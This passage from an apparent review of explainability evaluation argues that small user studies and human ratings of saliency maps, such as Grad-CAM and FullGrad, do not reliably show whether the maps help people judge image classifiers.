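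Chance differences in people's accuracy also make it hard to test whether a score predicts usefulness. On the leaves, the variance of the six methods' average accuracies is about 3.8. With 30 people per group and a standard deviation of about 10 points, chance alone would produce a variance of about 10² / 30 ≈ 3.3. So although several methods beat having no map, the differences among the six may be almost entirely noise, which no score could predict. The same is true of the foxes. Only the huskies, where the variance is about 41 and chance would produce about 6.5, give a ranking reliable enough to test a score against.

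Pooling all 18 points lowers the correlation needed for significance to about 0.47, but the points aren't comparable. Deletion depends on each classifier's confidence, and Utility depends on how well each scenario's baseline group did.

The data therefore don't establish whether the scores predict usefulness. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 would need about 29 methods. At the $50 per method that Colin and colleagues estimate, this would cost about $1,450 for one scenario, although noise in people's accuracy would raise both the number of methods needed and the cost. Until somebody runs such an experiment, papers should present a better Deletion score only as evidence of faithfulness under one way of removing pixels.

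### Ratings in place of performance

Ratings of a map, unlike computed scores, come from people. They are quick to collect, and they measure whether people like the tool, which developers need to know because people are unlikely to keep using a tool they dislike. But ratings can miss whether the map is useful, much as computed scores can.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026) reports a study in which 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision rated plain gradient maps from three networks. The first network had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images to make a network harder to fool. The third had adversarial training plus a step that smooths its internal feature maps. The students saw 20 images from two collections of small pictures, with a map from each network for every image.

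| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient information", 1 to 5 | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification, 1 to 5 | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Accuracy on clothing pictures | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy on everyday objects | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Faithfulness (ROAD), clothing | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness (ROAD), everyday objects | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

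The students trusted the ordinary networks least, although they were about ten percentage points more accurate than the others on unaltered images. There was some reason to trust the adversarially trained networks more, since they were far better on images altered to fool them (54% against 5% on the everyday objects), but the students couldn't have known this from the maps. They called the ordinary networks' maps "too noisy" and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object. Their ratings rose by about a point while the faithfulness score hardly changed, so they were apparently judging how tidy and plausible the maps looked.

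The paper measured how sufficient and trustworthy people found the maps, and concludes that smoothing improves both perceptions. The students did not have to predict an output or find an error, so it is unclear whether the maps became more useful. Asking them which classifications were wrong would have shown whether their trust was well placed.

The experiment by Kares and colleagues measured both satisfaction and performance. Its confidence intervals rule out a difference in satisfaction of more than about a third of a point between Grad-CAM and the other methods, so the ratings did not reveal the difference in performance. The Grad-CAM group also gave its maps almost 4 out of 5, even though it was wrong 37% of the time. A ResNet50 classifies roughly three quarters of ImageNet's photographs correctly, so if the photographs in the test were typical, a person who answered "correct" every time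 would have been wrong only about 25% of the time.

Ratings can also rank methods in nearly the opposite order to a task. *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods* (Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues, 2021) reports three surveys on nine methods, with about 20 to 25 responses each. In one, people saw an image of an animal with maps for the classifier's four highest-scoring classes and had to pick the map for the true class. Grad-CAM came first with 43.9% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, while FullGrad, which combines gradients from all the layers, got 23.7%. In another, people rated whether a method's maps highlighted the same parts of a bird across several photographs. FullGrad came first with 4.51 out of 5 and Grad-CAM last with 3.22.

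The questions and the pictures differed, so these results don't strictly contradict each other. A method that outlines the whole bird every time is consistent, but that may also make its maps look alike for every class. When Samuel and colleagues asked whether maps justified a classifier's mistakes, the averages for all nine methods fell between 3.11 and 3.38, with standard deviations above 1, so their ranking means very little.

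Ratings did agree with performance in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, where people named the contents of a small visible region and later rated how well it depicted the class. They could judge this by looking, because a region that shows the top of a lighthouse obviously depicts a lighthouse. But people can't judge how well a map explains a classifier unless they already know what the classifier relies on.
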